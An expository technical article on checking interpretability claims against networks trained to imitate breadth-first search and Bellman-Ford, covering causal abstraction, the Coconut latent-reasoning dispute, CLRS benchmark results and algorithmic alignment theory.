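# Testing abstraction claims on networks trained to execute graph algorithms

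## Why test on networks that were taught a known algorithm

An abstraction claim is the claim that a stated algorithm describes how a neural network computes its output. Researchers make such claims in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain trained networks as procedures a person can follow. The claims are hard to check because training produces the network's procedure as thousands or billions of numerical weights, and a researcher who proposes an algorithm usually has nothing to compare it with. Neural algorithmic reasoning, a neighbouring field, trains networks to imitate textbook algorithms one step at a time. Researchers in this field choose the algorithm before training, so they seem to have a known answer to check a claim against.

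The dispute over a language model called Coconut shows how hard it is to test such claims without a known algorithm to compare against. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 to feed its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing out a reasoning step in words. One of their test tasks, ProsQA, gives the model statements of the form "every X is a Y" and asks which of two categories an individual falls under. Answering requires finding a path through a graph. They concluded that the model performs breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores all paths from a starting point in parallel. To support this, they stopped the model after one or two hidden steps, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each concept it might name next.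 In their worked example, the most probable concept after one hidden step had probability 0.33. After two steps, the model assigned 0.87 to a child of a different candidate, so it had not simply followed the concept it first ranked highest.

Other groups studied the same kind of model and reached different accounts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, cut the hidden steps short and found that on ProsQA the model rarely needed any of them to reach its usual answer, though they allow that some search may still happen while the model processes the question. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model with no feedback of internal vectors and found the supposed signature of breadth-first search there too; removing the hidden steps from Coconut lowered its accuracy from 98.0 to 97.8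 per cent. According to *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026), the fine-tuned model finds the answer in a single pass and then copies it through the hidden steps. Cheng and Zhang (2026), however, in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, report a real forward search in small models of a related design, which they trained from scratch. These findings may all be correct, since the models differ, but no group could check its account against a record of the procedure its network runs, because no such record exists.

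### Two algorithms on one small graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. An edge may have a weight, a number that can be thought of as its length. As an example, suppose a graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, with s as the source. Its five edges run in both directions: s–a (weight 2), s–b (weight 5), a–b (weight 1), a–c (weight 7) and b–c (weight 3).

Breadth-first search finds every node reachable from a source node. *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers* (2024) describes the textbook version, which keeps a queue of nodes to visit and visits the source first, then its neighbours, then their neighbours. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a version without the queue. Each node holds a single bit, which starts at 1 for the source and 0 for every other node. All nodes update at once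 at each step. A node's bit changes to 1 if any neighbour's bit is already 1, regardless of edge weights, and never changes back.

Bellman-Ford finds the length of the shortest path from the source to every node. Each node stores a distance, which starts at 0 for the source and infinity for the rest. At each step, every node adds each neighbour's current distance to the weight of the edge connecting them, then keeps the smallest of these sums and its own old distance.

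| Step | Bellman-Ford distances (s, a, b, c) | Nodes reached by breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, ∞, ∞, ∞) | s |
| 1 | (0, 2, 5, ∞) | s, a, b |
| 2 | (0, 2, 3, 8) | s, a, b, c |
| 3 | (0, 2, 3, 6) | s, a, b, c |

In the second step, node b drops from 5 to 3, because the route through a has length 2 + 1. Node c gets its first finite candidate distances, 2 + 7 = 9 through a and 5 + 3 = 8 through b, and keeps the 8. All nodes update together, so the candidate through b uses b's old distance of 5, and c needs a third step to come down to 3 + 3 = 6. A fourth step would change nothing. Breadth-first search reaches every node in two steps.

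### What an abstraction claim adds to correct answers

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that anyone with a trained network's weights can account for every output in terms of vectors and matrices, but that such an account gives a human reader no understanding. They ask when a simpler algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of those details, and they answer using causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that sets its value from the values of other variables. Bellman-Ford on the example graph is a causal model with sixteen variables, one for the distance of each of the four nodes at each step from 0 to 3. The update rule is the mechanism for every distance after step 0.

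The model is causal because one can intervene on it by overwriting a variable and letting the remaining mechanisms run. Changing b's distance after step 2 from 3 to 1 makes c finish at 4 instead of 6. Changing c's distance after step 2 from 8 to 20 still leaves c at 6 at the end, because the path through b gives a distance lower than either value. The algorithm therefore yields predictions for many situations that never occur in an ordinary run.

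A neural network is also a causal model, with its neurons as the variables. An abstraction claim consists of a map that translates the network's states into the algorithm's states, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes the map, and the assertion that intervening on the network has the same effect as the matching intervention on the algorithm. Correct answers are evidence only for the case without interventions. Researchers disagree about how much freedom the map should have. *Parasite Features* (2026) notes that some definitions let the network encode a variable latently, with no neuron dedicated to it, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of admissible maps as a separate question.

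Addition gives a simple example of the difference. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) imagine a network that outputs x + y + z and the hypothesis that it adds x and y first, storing the sum at some location. The test runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activity at that location with the activity it had on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a network that stored y + z there would also output 12, from 1 + 5 + 6, because every number in the second input is larger by three. If the second input were (4, 5, 9) instead, storing x + y would still give 12, while storing y + z would give 15. One successful swap is therefore weak evidence, and Geiger and colleagues require agreement for all pairs of inputs.

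A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. Its success does not show that the network uses that quantity. Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this by constructing a network in which a probe finds information that, by design, has no influence on the output. The probabilities from Coconut might also have no influence on that network's output.

A network trained on a graph task can give the same answers as a known algorithm without following the same procedure. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-layer graph network to output both shortest distances and reachability, and the network scored 100 per cent on reachability on a large test set. The paper then isolated the 11 connections, out of 18,432, that produced these answers. They reused the network's internal value for the shortest distance instead of running a separate breadth-first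 search. The network multiplied that value by about −0.29 and added about 2.65, so that a small distance came out as "reachable" and a large one as "unreachable".

An idealised version of this trick on the example graph would mark a node as reached whenever its Bellman-Ford distance is finite. As the table above shows, the marks would then match those of breadth-first search after every step, so even a complete record of the marks at each step would not distinguish the two procedures. An intervention would distinguish them. If the marks on a and b are erased after step 1, breadth-first search fails to reach c at step 2, while the distance version still reaches c at that step because its next step depends only on the distances.

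Other methods can produce the same answers. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) hypothesizes that transformers trained on graph search work from all nodes at once. The vector for each node holds the set of nodes reachable from it within some number of steps, and later layers merge these sets. In the example, the set for s would start with s, a and b, and the set for a would start with all four nodes, so a single merge completes the search from s. Each merge can double the reach, while breadth-first search gains only one edge per step. Even the queue and one-bit versions of breadth-first search differ, because only the queue imposes an order of visits. The claim that a network runs breadth-first search is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies the variables and the update rule.

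### Where to look inside a graph network

Graph neural networks make it easier to state such a claim precisely, because their own update rule has nearly the same form as these algorithms. A graph network keeps a vector $h_v$ for each node $v$ and revises it by message passing:

$$h_v^{(t+1)} = U\Big(h_v^{(t)},\ \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t)}, h_u^{(t)}, w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge between $u$ and $v$. The function $M$ computes a message from each neighbour. The symbol $\bigoplus$ stands for an operation that combines the messages without regard to their order, such as a sum, a maximum or a minimum, and $U$ produces the new vector from the old one and the combined message. Training sets the weights inside $M$ and $U$. The Bellman-Ford update, with $d_v$ for the distance at node $v$, reads:

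$$d_v^{(t+1)} = \min\Big(d_v^{(t)},\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(d_u^{(t)} + w_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

The two correspond part by part. The distance plays the role of the vector, adding the edge weight that of $M$, the inner minimum that of $\bigoplus$, and the outer minimum that of $U$. The outer minimum includes the node's own old value. Without that value, the distance at s would change from 0 to infinity at the first step, because both its neighbours start at infinity. Breadth-first search fits the same form, with bits in place of distances and a maximum in place of the minimum. A transformer layer resembles message passing on a complete graph, in which every token receives a message from every other and the attention weights set how much each message counts.

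This correspondence makes the answer key specific. If a graph network with one round of message passing per step has learned Bellman-Ford, then after round 2 the vector at b should encode a 3 and the vector at c an 8, and changing the vector at b should change c's final distance by a known amount. Nobody could make predictions this specific for Coconut.

### Two questions and a catch

Veličković and colleagues trained their networks on the intermediate states of the algorithm, which later work calls hints, as well as on its result. A network trained this way is a step-trained network, and the algorithm it was taught is its reference algorithm. One question is whether interpretability methods can recover the reference algorithm from a step-trained network. Another is whether success there is evidence about networks trained without the steps. The second question matters more in practice, because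 people mostly want to explain networks that have no reference algorithm.

Training a network on an algorithm's steps does not guarantee that it implements the algorithm. Training on hints penalises wrong outputs at each step but does not specify how the network should produce the right ones. A network using the finite-distance trick, for example, would get every reachability hint right. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient, warns that graph networks easily learn "clever hacks" that sidestep the procedure they are supposed to execute. For Bellman-Ford, *Mind The Gap* (2025) hypothesises that trained networks struggle partly because they cannot faithfully track cumulative path distances.

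Cheng and Zhang found that a network can rely on a shortcut despite step-by-step supervision and high accuracy within its training range. They trained five variants of one small transformer on path-finding problems that took three to six steps, then tested them on problems of seven to twelve. The variant trained on written-out proofs did worst on the longer problems. Its choice of first step depended heavily on how many edges ran into and out of the source's neighbours. Because of how the graphs were generated, this local cue is a fair but imperfect predictor of which neighbour leads to the goal. Reversing the cue while keeping the correct answer the same strongly affected both the variant's first step and its final answer. Two variants trained on answers alone, with hidden steps like Coconut's, did best, and in one of them interventions on the hidden steps had roughly the effects expected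 from a forward search. These results don't establish that showing a network the steps does harm, because a shortest proof contains only the path that a search would return, so the proof-trained variant never saw the steps of breadth-first search.

This makes it hard to grade interpretability methods by their results on these networks. If a method fails to find Bellman-Ford in a network trained on Bellman-Ford, the method may be at fault, or the network may compute something else. A reported match can also mislead. If a method had reported that the network of He and colleagues determines reachability by breadth-first search, the result would have agreed with the training task but been wrong about the network.

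## Training a network on the steps of an algorithm

To train a network to imitate Bellman-Ford, researchers run the algorithm on many small graphs and record its state after every step. The network then has to reproduce these states. How closely its internal computation must resemble the algorithm depends on what the researchers record, and on whether the network computes each step from the recorded state or from its own previous prediction.

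### Encoder, processor and decoder

Most step-trained networks have three parts, an arrangement that researchers call encode-process-decode. In 2019, Veličković and colleagues wrote one step of it as follows:

$$z_i^{(t)} = f\big(x_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t-1)}\big), \qquad H^{(t)} = P\big(Z^{(t)}, E\big), \qquad y_i^{(t)} = g\big(z_i^{(t)}, h_i^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $x_i^{(t)}$ is the algorithm's current state at node $i$, for instance the node's distance from the source. The encoder $f$ combines this state with $h_i^{(t-1)}$, the node's vector from the previous step, which starts at zero. The processor $P$ takes the encoded states $Z^{(t)}$ of all nodes and the edge weights $E$, and runs one round of message passing to produce the new vectors $H^{(t)}$. The decoder $g$ translates each node's vector into the quantities the algorithm would have computed, which become the state for the next step. The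 same three functions run at every step with the same weights, so one network can run for any number of steps on a graph of any size.

At step 2 of Bellman-Ford, node b in the four-node example graph has a current distance of 5. The encoder turns that number into a vector, and the processor combines messages from b's neighbours s, a and c. If the network imitates the algorithm correctly, the decoder should read a distance of 3 from b's new vector and identify node a as b's predecessor, the neighbour just before b on the best route found so far. To find predecessors, the decoder scores every pair of neighbouring nodes and picks the highest-scoring neighbour for each node.

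Veličković and colleagues made the encoder and decoder linear, apart from that scoring function, so that the processor has to perform most of the computation. Another linear layer estimates when the run should stop.

### The loss, and two ways to run a step

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions are from their targets. With hints, the loss has this form:

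$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\hat{y}, y) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{k} \ell_k\big(\hat{s}_k^{(t)}, s_k^{(t)}\big)$$

The first term compares the final answer with the correct one. In the double sum, $s_k^{(t)}$ is the recorded value of hint $k$ after step $t$, and $\hat{s}_k^{(t)}$ is the decoder's value. The penalty $\ell_k$ is the squared error for a distance and the cross-entropy for a bit or a predecessor. Cross-entropy grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct option. Without the double sum, the network is trained only on the answer. *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner* (Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) averages the hint losses over hints and steps instead of summing them, so a long run does not give the hints more weight against the answer. In both versions, the loss depends only on the decoder's outputs.

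During training, the state supplied for the next step can be either the correct recorded state (teacher forcing) or the network's own prediction (a rollout). When the network is used after training, it has no recorded states, so it always runs as a rollout.

Errors can accumulate in a rollout. Suppose a network always chooses the right neighbour but makes each sum 10 per cent too large. On the example graph, the shortest route to c runs through a and b, over edges of weight 2, 1 and 3. Under teacher forcing, the network starts step 3 from b's true distance and computes c's distance as (3 + 3) × 1.1 = 6.6. In a rollout, it computes 2 × 1.1 = 2.2 for a, (2.2 + 1) × 1.1 = 3.52 for b and (3.52 + 3) × 1.1 = 7.17 for c. The true distance to c is 6, so the error is 1.17 in the rollout, almost twice the 0.6 under teacher forcing. The first edge's contribution grows by a factor of 1.1 at every step,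 so after ten steps it is 2.6 times the edge's true weight.

Bellman-Ford can correct a distance that is too high, but not one that is too low. If the network gives b a distance of 4 after step 2 when it should be 3, a correct next step lowers it to 3, because a's distance is still 2. If the network gives b a distance of 1, it stays at 1, because each node keeps the smaller of its old and new values.

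Training from the recorded start does not prepare a network for every state an experimenter might create. Ong (2023), in *Probing the foundations of neural algorithmic reasoning*, treats an algorithm as a chain of steps $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and the network as a matching chain $P_1, \dots, P_n$. Full step-level imitation would mean that every stretch of the network matches the same stretch of the algorithm:

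$$A_j \circ \dots \circ A_i \approx \text{dec} \circ P_j \circ \dots \circ P_i \circ \text{enc} \qquad \text{for all } i \le j$$

Ong notes that in practice, training may enforce this only for $i = 1$, that is, for runs that start at the beginning. Interventions also require it for runs that start in the middle. If someone overwrites b's distance after step 2 and lets the network continue, it often continues from a state that no ordinary run on that graph contains. Teacher forcing comes closer to full imitation because it inserts states in the middle of a run, but it inserts only correct states, and the network still carries over its own vector from the previous step.

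### The first experiments with breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford

Veličković and colleagues trained one processor on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford at the same time. They used 700 training graphs of 20 nodes each, 100 from each of seven families that included trees, grids and random graphs. Edge weights lay between 0.2 and 1. They tested it on graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes.

Their main comparison concerned the aggregator, the operation that combines a node's incoming messages. They expected the maximum to work best, because both algorithms make a discrete choice among neighbours. (A network can obtain Bellman-Ford's minimum by reversing the signs before and after taking a maximum.) The results, as percentages of nodes with the right final value, supported them:

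| Aggregator | Reachability, 100 nodes | Predecessor, 20 nodes | Predecessor, 50 nodes | Predecessor, 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 99.8 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 88.8 |
| Mean | 21.4 | 93.2 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Sum | 98.6 | 80.5 | 52.1 | 37.3 |

The mean did nearly as well as the maximum at the training size but performed poorly on larger graphs. With the sum, the network's values grew uncontrollably on larger graphs. Even with the maximum, accuracy on predecessors fell steadily as graph size increased, reaching 67.7 per cent at 1,500 nodes.

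The paper concludes that supervising the network on distances clearly helps, but its results show a clear benefit only when the network also learned reachability. On 100-node graphs, the network that learned both algorithms found 88.8 per cent of predecessors, against 78.8 per cent for a network trained without intermediate states. A third network, which learned Bellman-Ford with distance hints but without the reachability task, found 81.1 per cent. On 20-node graphs, this third network found only 78.3 per cent, far below the 95.6 per cent found by the network trained without intermediate states.

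The authors attribute this to the subroutines that the two algorithms share. The way they represented infinity may also have played a part. They replaced it with the length of the longest shortest path plus one, which is 7 on the example graph. If this replacement is made after running the algorithm, the targets for node c become 7, 7, 8 and 6. The target rises before it falls, although a distance in Bellman-Ford never rises. The network receives a reachability bit that marks which of these numbers are real distances.

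The network's accuracy also depended on the kind of graph it was trained on. On 100-node trees, it found 97.3 per cent of final predecessors when trained only on trees, but 63.3 per cent when trained only on Erdős-Rényi graphs, which are random graphs where every pair of nodes has the same chance of being joined by an edge. Bellman-Ford itself works equally well on both kinds, so the network's procedure must have depended on regularities in its training graphs.

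### The CLRS benchmark

Researchers at first generated their own data for each paper, which made results hard to compare. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common dataset, named after the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, which is known as CLRS from its authors' initials. The dataset covers thirty algorithms, chosen from the 94 algorithms and data structures in the textbook. It leaves out NP-hard problems, because the researchers could not reliably compute correct answers for large inputs. It also leaves out tasks whose answer is a number, because different networks represent numbers differently, which would make scores hard to compare.

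The benchmark keeps Bellman-Ford as the task of finding each node's predecessor. The distances appear only as hints and don't count toward the score. The network that made every sum 10 per cent too large would therefore get a perfect score on the example graph, since it still picks the correct predecessor for every node.

Every piece of data in the benchmark is an input, a hint or an output, and belongs to a node, an edge or the whole graph. It also has one of five types:

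- a scalar, such as a distance
- a category out of several
- a mask, which is a yes-or-no bit
- a mask with exactly one "yes", which can mark the source
- a pointer to a node, such as a predecessor

Breadth-first search has two hints. *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* (2024), which builds on the benchmark, lists them as the set of nodes reached so far and each node's predecessor in the search. Bellman-Ford has three hints, namely each node's distance, a bit that separates real distances from infinity, and the predecessor. On the example graph, with nodes in the order s, a, b, c and a dash for a node without a predecessor yet, the complete hints are:

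| Step | Reached bits (both algorithms) | Predecessors in breadth-first search | Distances in Bellman-Ford | Predecessors in Bellman-Ford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | s, –, –, – | 0, ∞, ∞, ∞ | s, –, –, – |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | s, s, s, – | 0, 2, 5, ∞ | s, s, s, – |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | s, s, s, a | 0, 2, 3, 8 | s, s, a, b |
| 3 | (finished) | (finished) | 0, 2, 3, 6 | s, s, a, b |

The source points to itself by convention. The reached bits are the same for both algorithms, which is why checking whether a node's distance is finite shows whether it has been reached. A network trained on the Bellman-Ford hints has therefore also trained on the reachability hints of breadth-first search. The last step of Bellman-Ford changes only c's distance, and a network that skipped it would give the same final answer.

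The standard dataset has 1,000 training runs on inputs of 16 nodes, 32 validation runs of the same size and, for most algorithms, 32 test runs on 64 nodes. The score is the micro-F1, which combines precision and recall over all predictions pooled. Where each node has exactly one correct pointer, the score equals the share of correct pointers. Veličković and colleagues trained their baseline networks with random teacher forcing, supplying the correct hints with probability 0.5 at each step. At test time, they ran the networks for the same number of steps as the recorded run, so the networks did not have to predict when to stop.

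Networks that scored well at the training size often scored worse at the larger test size. The standard message-passing network's score on articulation points (nodes whose removal disconnects the graph) fell from 100 per cent with 16 nodes to 50.9 per cent with 64. Its score fell from 99.5 to 92.0 per cent on Bellman-Ford, and only from 100 to 99.9 per cent on breadth-first search.

A high score on breadth-first search is weak evidence that a network passes information along one edge at a time. Deep Sets, a baseline that passes no messages between nodes, scored 98.6 per cent on that task and 51.3 per cent on Bellman-Ford. Its decoder can compare pairs of nodes, and the test graphs require very little searching. Ibarz and colleagues report that most of the benchmark's graph tasks use graphs in which any two nodes are connected with probability 0.5. In a 64-node graph of that density, practically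 every node is within two edges of the source, so the search ends after two steps. *SALSA-CLRS* (2023) provides sparse graphs and a wider range of graph types for six algorithms, including breadth-first search but not Bellman-Ford. Searches on sparse graphs take more steps, which also gives errors more time to accumulate.

### From 51 to 76 per cent

Later in 2022, Ibarz and colleagues raised the average score over the thirty algorithms from 51.0 per cent, for the standard message-passing network, to 76.0 per cent. The table compares the two models by family of algorithms, with each model trained separately on each algorithm.

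| Family | Algorithms | Standard message passing (%) | Ibarz and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | breadth-first and depth-first search, topological sort, articulation points, bridges, strongly connected components, Kruskal, Prim, Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra, shortest paths in acyclic graphs, Floyd-Warshall | 63 | 81 |
| Sorting | insertion sort, bubble sort, heapsort, quicksort | 12 | 60 |
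| Searching | minimum, binary search, quickselect | 41 | 59 |
| Dynamic programming | matrix chain order, longest common subsequence, optimal search tree | 65 | 82 |
| Geometry | segment intersection, Graham scan, Jarvis' march | 73 | 94 |
| Greedy | activity selection, task scheduling | 82 | 91 |
| Strings | naive matching, Knuth-Morris-Pratt | 3 | 49 |
| Divide and conquer | maximum subarray | 20 | 76 |

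Ibarz and colleagues made several changes to training. They generated fresh examples throughout, varied the graphs' density and their size up to 16 nodes, and removed teacher forcing. The earlier networks had needed teacher forcing because losses on numerical hints otherwise tended to grow without bound along a run. The network decodes a distance into a number and encodes that number again for the next step, and each pass can enlarge an error. They gave the encoder smaller initial weights for such numbers and capped the size of each training update, after which the network could train on its own predictions. When they removed their improvements one at a time from a network trained on all the tasks, restoring teacher forcing hurt performance most.

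They also changed the processor. A gate lets each node keep its old vector unless there is reason to change it, which suits algorithms that update only a few nodes per step. Another addition gives each pair of nodes its own vector and updates it by considering every possible third node. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm, which finds the shortest paths between all pairs of nodes, works in this way. It improves its estimate of the distance from $i$ to $j$ with

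$$d_{ij} = \min_k \,(d_{ik} + d_{kj})$$

The score rose from 26.7 to 48.5 per cent on Floyd-Warshall and from 92.0 to 97.4 per cent on Bellman-Ford. A score of 97.4 per cent still means one or two wrong predecessors in an average 64-node graph.

A single processor trained on all thirty algorithms, with a separate encoder and decoder for each, matched the specialised networks on average. It used these changes except for the gate, which lowered performance when one processor learned every task. To save memory, Ibarz and colleagues cut the runs into pieces of 16 steps. Pieces without the end of a run have hint losses but no output loss, so the cutting also changed the balance between the two. Average performance improved significantly, and only Bellman-Ford got worse.

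The 2022 network scored lowest on quickselect (0.5 per cent), Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching (19.5), heapsort (31.0), strongly connected components (43.4) and depth-first search (47.8). In the benchmark paper, Veličković and colleagues linked such failures to long rollouts, as in depth-first search, and to recursion, as in quickselect. Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford are among the easiest algorithms, which makes them convenient for testing interpretability methods, but results on them may not apply to algorithms with long sequential runs.

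### Training transformers on written steps

Researchers can also write out an algorithm's intermediate states as text and train a language model on them. *The CLRS-Text Algorithmic Reasoning Language Benchmark* (2024) provides such text for all thirty algorithms and uses it to fine-tune language models that each execute many algorithms.

Standard language-model training amounts to full teacher forcing, because the model predicts each piece of text from the correct text before it. When the model later writes out a run by itself, it continues from its own output, so its runs can be unreliable even if it is highly accurate on single steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes only about 60 per cent of 50-step runs without error.

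*Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* compares language models fine-tuned on intermediate steps with models fine-tuned only on inputs and final answers. It covers breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra's algorithm (another shortest-path method), Floyd-Warshall and Prim's algorithm, which builds the cheapest tree that connects all nodes. The step-trained models were far more accurate on intermediate steps, but this did not always give better answers:

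- On breadth-first search, the answer-only model did well on final answers at every graph size, and the step-trained model was less consistent.
- On depth-first search, the step-trained model became less accurate with each successive step, and the training on steps seems to have cost it some accuracy on final answers.
- On Floyd-Warshall, the answer-only model collapsed as graphs grew, while the step-trained model behaved consistently across sizes.
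- On Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, the step-trained model improved on larger graphs, in both its steps and its answers.

The benefit was largest for algorithms with long runs. On Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms, the answer-only models also made many errors at intermediate steps, probably because they gave their final solution when the prompt asked for a partial one.

A transformer could write every step of an algorithm correctly without computing each step from the previous one. At every point, it can attend to the original graph and to everything it has written so far, so it could work out the state after step 3 directly from the graph, without using the state after step 2.

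### One order among many, and a linear readout

A set of hints describes one way to carry out an algorithm, and there are usually other correct ways. The version of Bellman-Ford in the table updates all nodes at once. A textbook version goes through the edges one at a time and uses each new distance immediately. If it processes the edges of the example graph in the order s–a, s–b, a–b, a–c, b–c, it sets a to 2, b to 5 and then 3, and c to 9 and then 6. All the distances are final after one pass. In the reverse order it needs three passes, and the distances after each pass are the same as in the table. A network that used the faster order would run Bellman-Ford correctly but still incur a penalty for not matching the hints.

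Ties create a similar choice. In breadth-first search, c can have either a or b as its predecessor, because the search reaches both at step 1. The benchmark resolves ties by giving every node a position number and choosing the node with the smaller number. A network has to learn this rule to score well, although the rule isn't part of breadth-first search.

The benchmark's hints are also designed to suit the networks. They skip loops in which the order of the work makes no difference, and each hint is meant to be predictable from the one before with a single round of message passing. Other papers record breadth-first search differently. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) uses only reachability bits as hints, whereas the specification in *Are Large-Language Models Graph Algorithmic Reasoners?* includes a queue and the node that the algorithm has just removed from it.

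In the 2019 experiments, a network trained on Prim's algorithm, which adds one node to its tree at a time, often departed from the recorded order but still found most of the answer. On 100-node graphs, the network with the maximum aggregator picked the same next node as the algorithm only 41.4 per cent of the time, yet it gave 90.0 per cent of nodes the right predecessor in the finished tree.

The decoder matters for later tests because it is usually linear. For a distance, it computes

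$$\hat{d}_v = w \cdot h_v + b$$

where $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ a constant. Training on the distance hints therefore pushes the network to store each distance along the direction $w$ in the node's vector. If a linear probe later finds the distance there, it has found only what the loss demanded.

In most of these designs, the distance also reaches the next step in two ways. The decoder's prediction goes back in through the encoder, and the node's old vector, which contains the same information, goes in beside it. If an experimenter changes b's fed-back distance from 3 to 1 but leaves its vector alone, the processor receives two conflicting values, and the result may depend on which one it uses. Bellman-Ford doesn't need the second path, because the current distances and the edge weights fully determine the next distances. Without the carried-over vector, the fed-back hints would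 be the network's only memory between steps, so changing a hint would change everything the next step receives about that quantity, unless another hint also encodes it.

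## Choosing an architecture that fits the algorithm

Training on hints alone has not been enough to make networks execute algorithms on larger inputs (*KNARsack*, 2025), so researchers also design the architecture to suit the algorithm. This practice is based on the theory of algorithmic alignment, which Xu, Li and colleagues introduced in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (2019) to explain why some architectures learn a task from fewer examples than others. Some later writers also treat alignment as a sign that the trained network runs the matching algorithm internally, which is a much stronger claim.

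### The definition and the theorem

Xu and colleagues compare three kinds of network. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feedforward network that takes the whole input as one list of numbers. Deep Sets applies an MLP to each object separately, sums the results and applies another MLP to the sum. A graph network applies an MLP to pairs of objects. In principle all three can approximate the same functions of a set of objects, so differences in test accuracy must come from how well they learn from limited examples.

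The sample complexity $C_A(g, \varepsilon, \delta)$ measures how hard a function $g$ is to learn with a training procedure $A$. It is the smallest number of random examples after which the learned function is within $\varepsilon$ of $g$ on a new input from the same distribution with probability at least $1-\delta$.

Now take a network with $n$ modules, which are usually MLPs. Functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ generate $g$ if the network computes $g$ once each module is replaced by its function. The network aligns with $g$ at the level $(M, \varepsilon, \delta)$ if such functions exist and

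$$n \cdot \max_i C_{A_i}(f_i, \varepsilon, \delta) \le M$$

A small $M$ means good alignment. If a network has seven modules and none of their functions takes more than 1,000 examples to learn, then $M$ can be 7,000. The definition concerns functions that could replace the modules, and does not restrict what the modules compute after training.

Xu and colleagues prove that a network with this alignment can learn $g$ from $M$ examples, with an error of order $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability of order $\delta$. The proof needs three assumptions:

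- Small changes in a module's training inputs change the learned function by at most $L_0$ times the largest of those changes.
- The modules train one after another. Each receives the outputs of the trained modules before it, and its labels are the correct intermediate results.
- A learned module enlarges the difference between two inputs by at most a factor $L_1$.

### What each network has to learn for Bellman-Ford

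In a graph network that combines messages by taking their minimum, the message module only has to learn the addition $d_u + w_{uv}$. The architecture already takes the minimum and repeats the update.

A plain MLP has none of this structure. For node c in the four-node example graph, it would have to learn the function

$$d_c = \min(w_{sa}+w_{ac},\ w_{sb}+w_{bc},\ w_{sa}+w_{ab}+w_{bc},\ w_{sb}+w_{ab}+w_{ac})$$

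With the example weights this is min(9, 8, 6, 13) = 6. Every other node has its own expression, and the number of possible routes grows very quickly with the size of the graph. Xu and colleagues describe this as having to learn the algorithm's entire loop instead of one step.

"What Can Neural Networks Reason About?" compares how many training examples a graph network and an MLP need to learn a simple function, the sum of squared differences over all pairs of $\ell$ objects. The graph network learns one squared difference and reuses it, while the MLP has to learn it again for every pair. The bound on the MLP's sample complexity is larger by a factor of order $\ell^2$, or about 400 for 20 objects. Both are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't prove that the MLP needs more examples.

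The experiments are better evidence for that. In one, the networks had to find the lowest-cost way to defeat a given monster in a game, which is a shortest-path problem with an unfamiliar cost function. Doubling the training set from 40,000 to 80,000 games raised the accuracy of a graph network with four rounds of message passing by 23 per cent, and that of Deep Sets by 0.2 per cent.

Alignment also depends on how the input is presented. An MLP scored 9 per cent at finding the difference between the highest and lowest values among 25 treasures. It scored 100 per cent once the treasures were sorted by value, because the task then required only a single subtraction.

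### Why the minimum matters outside the training range

The theorem covers only new inputs from the training distribution, so it can't explain why some networks also work on larger graphs or longer distances. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied that problem for networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. A network with one layer of such units computes

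$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i \max(0,\ w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

As the input moves away from the origin in a straight line, each unit eventually either stays at zero or stays positive. A positive unit is a linear function of its input, so the whole sum becomes linear too. If a network learned $x^2$ between −1 and 1 and continued with slope 2 beyond that range, it would predict 5 at $x = 3$, where the correct value is 9.

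This argument alone does not show how soon the network becomes linear. The 2020 paper proves that two-layer networks do so quickly in an idealised setting with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost perfectly linear just outside the range of the training data.

A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate an addition but not most nonlinear functions. With a minimum as aggregator, addition is all that the message module needs. If the aggregator is a sum, the modules have to produce the minimum themselves. One way to do so is the approximation

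$$\min_u c_u \approx -\log \sum_u e^{-c_u}$$

At step 2 of the example, node b has candidate distances of 5 through s and 3 through a. The formula gives 2.87, close to the true minimum of 3. But the modules have to learn an exponential and a logarithm, and they would extend both as straight lines outside the training range. This fits Veličković and colleagues' finding that the sum did far worse than the maximum on large graphs.

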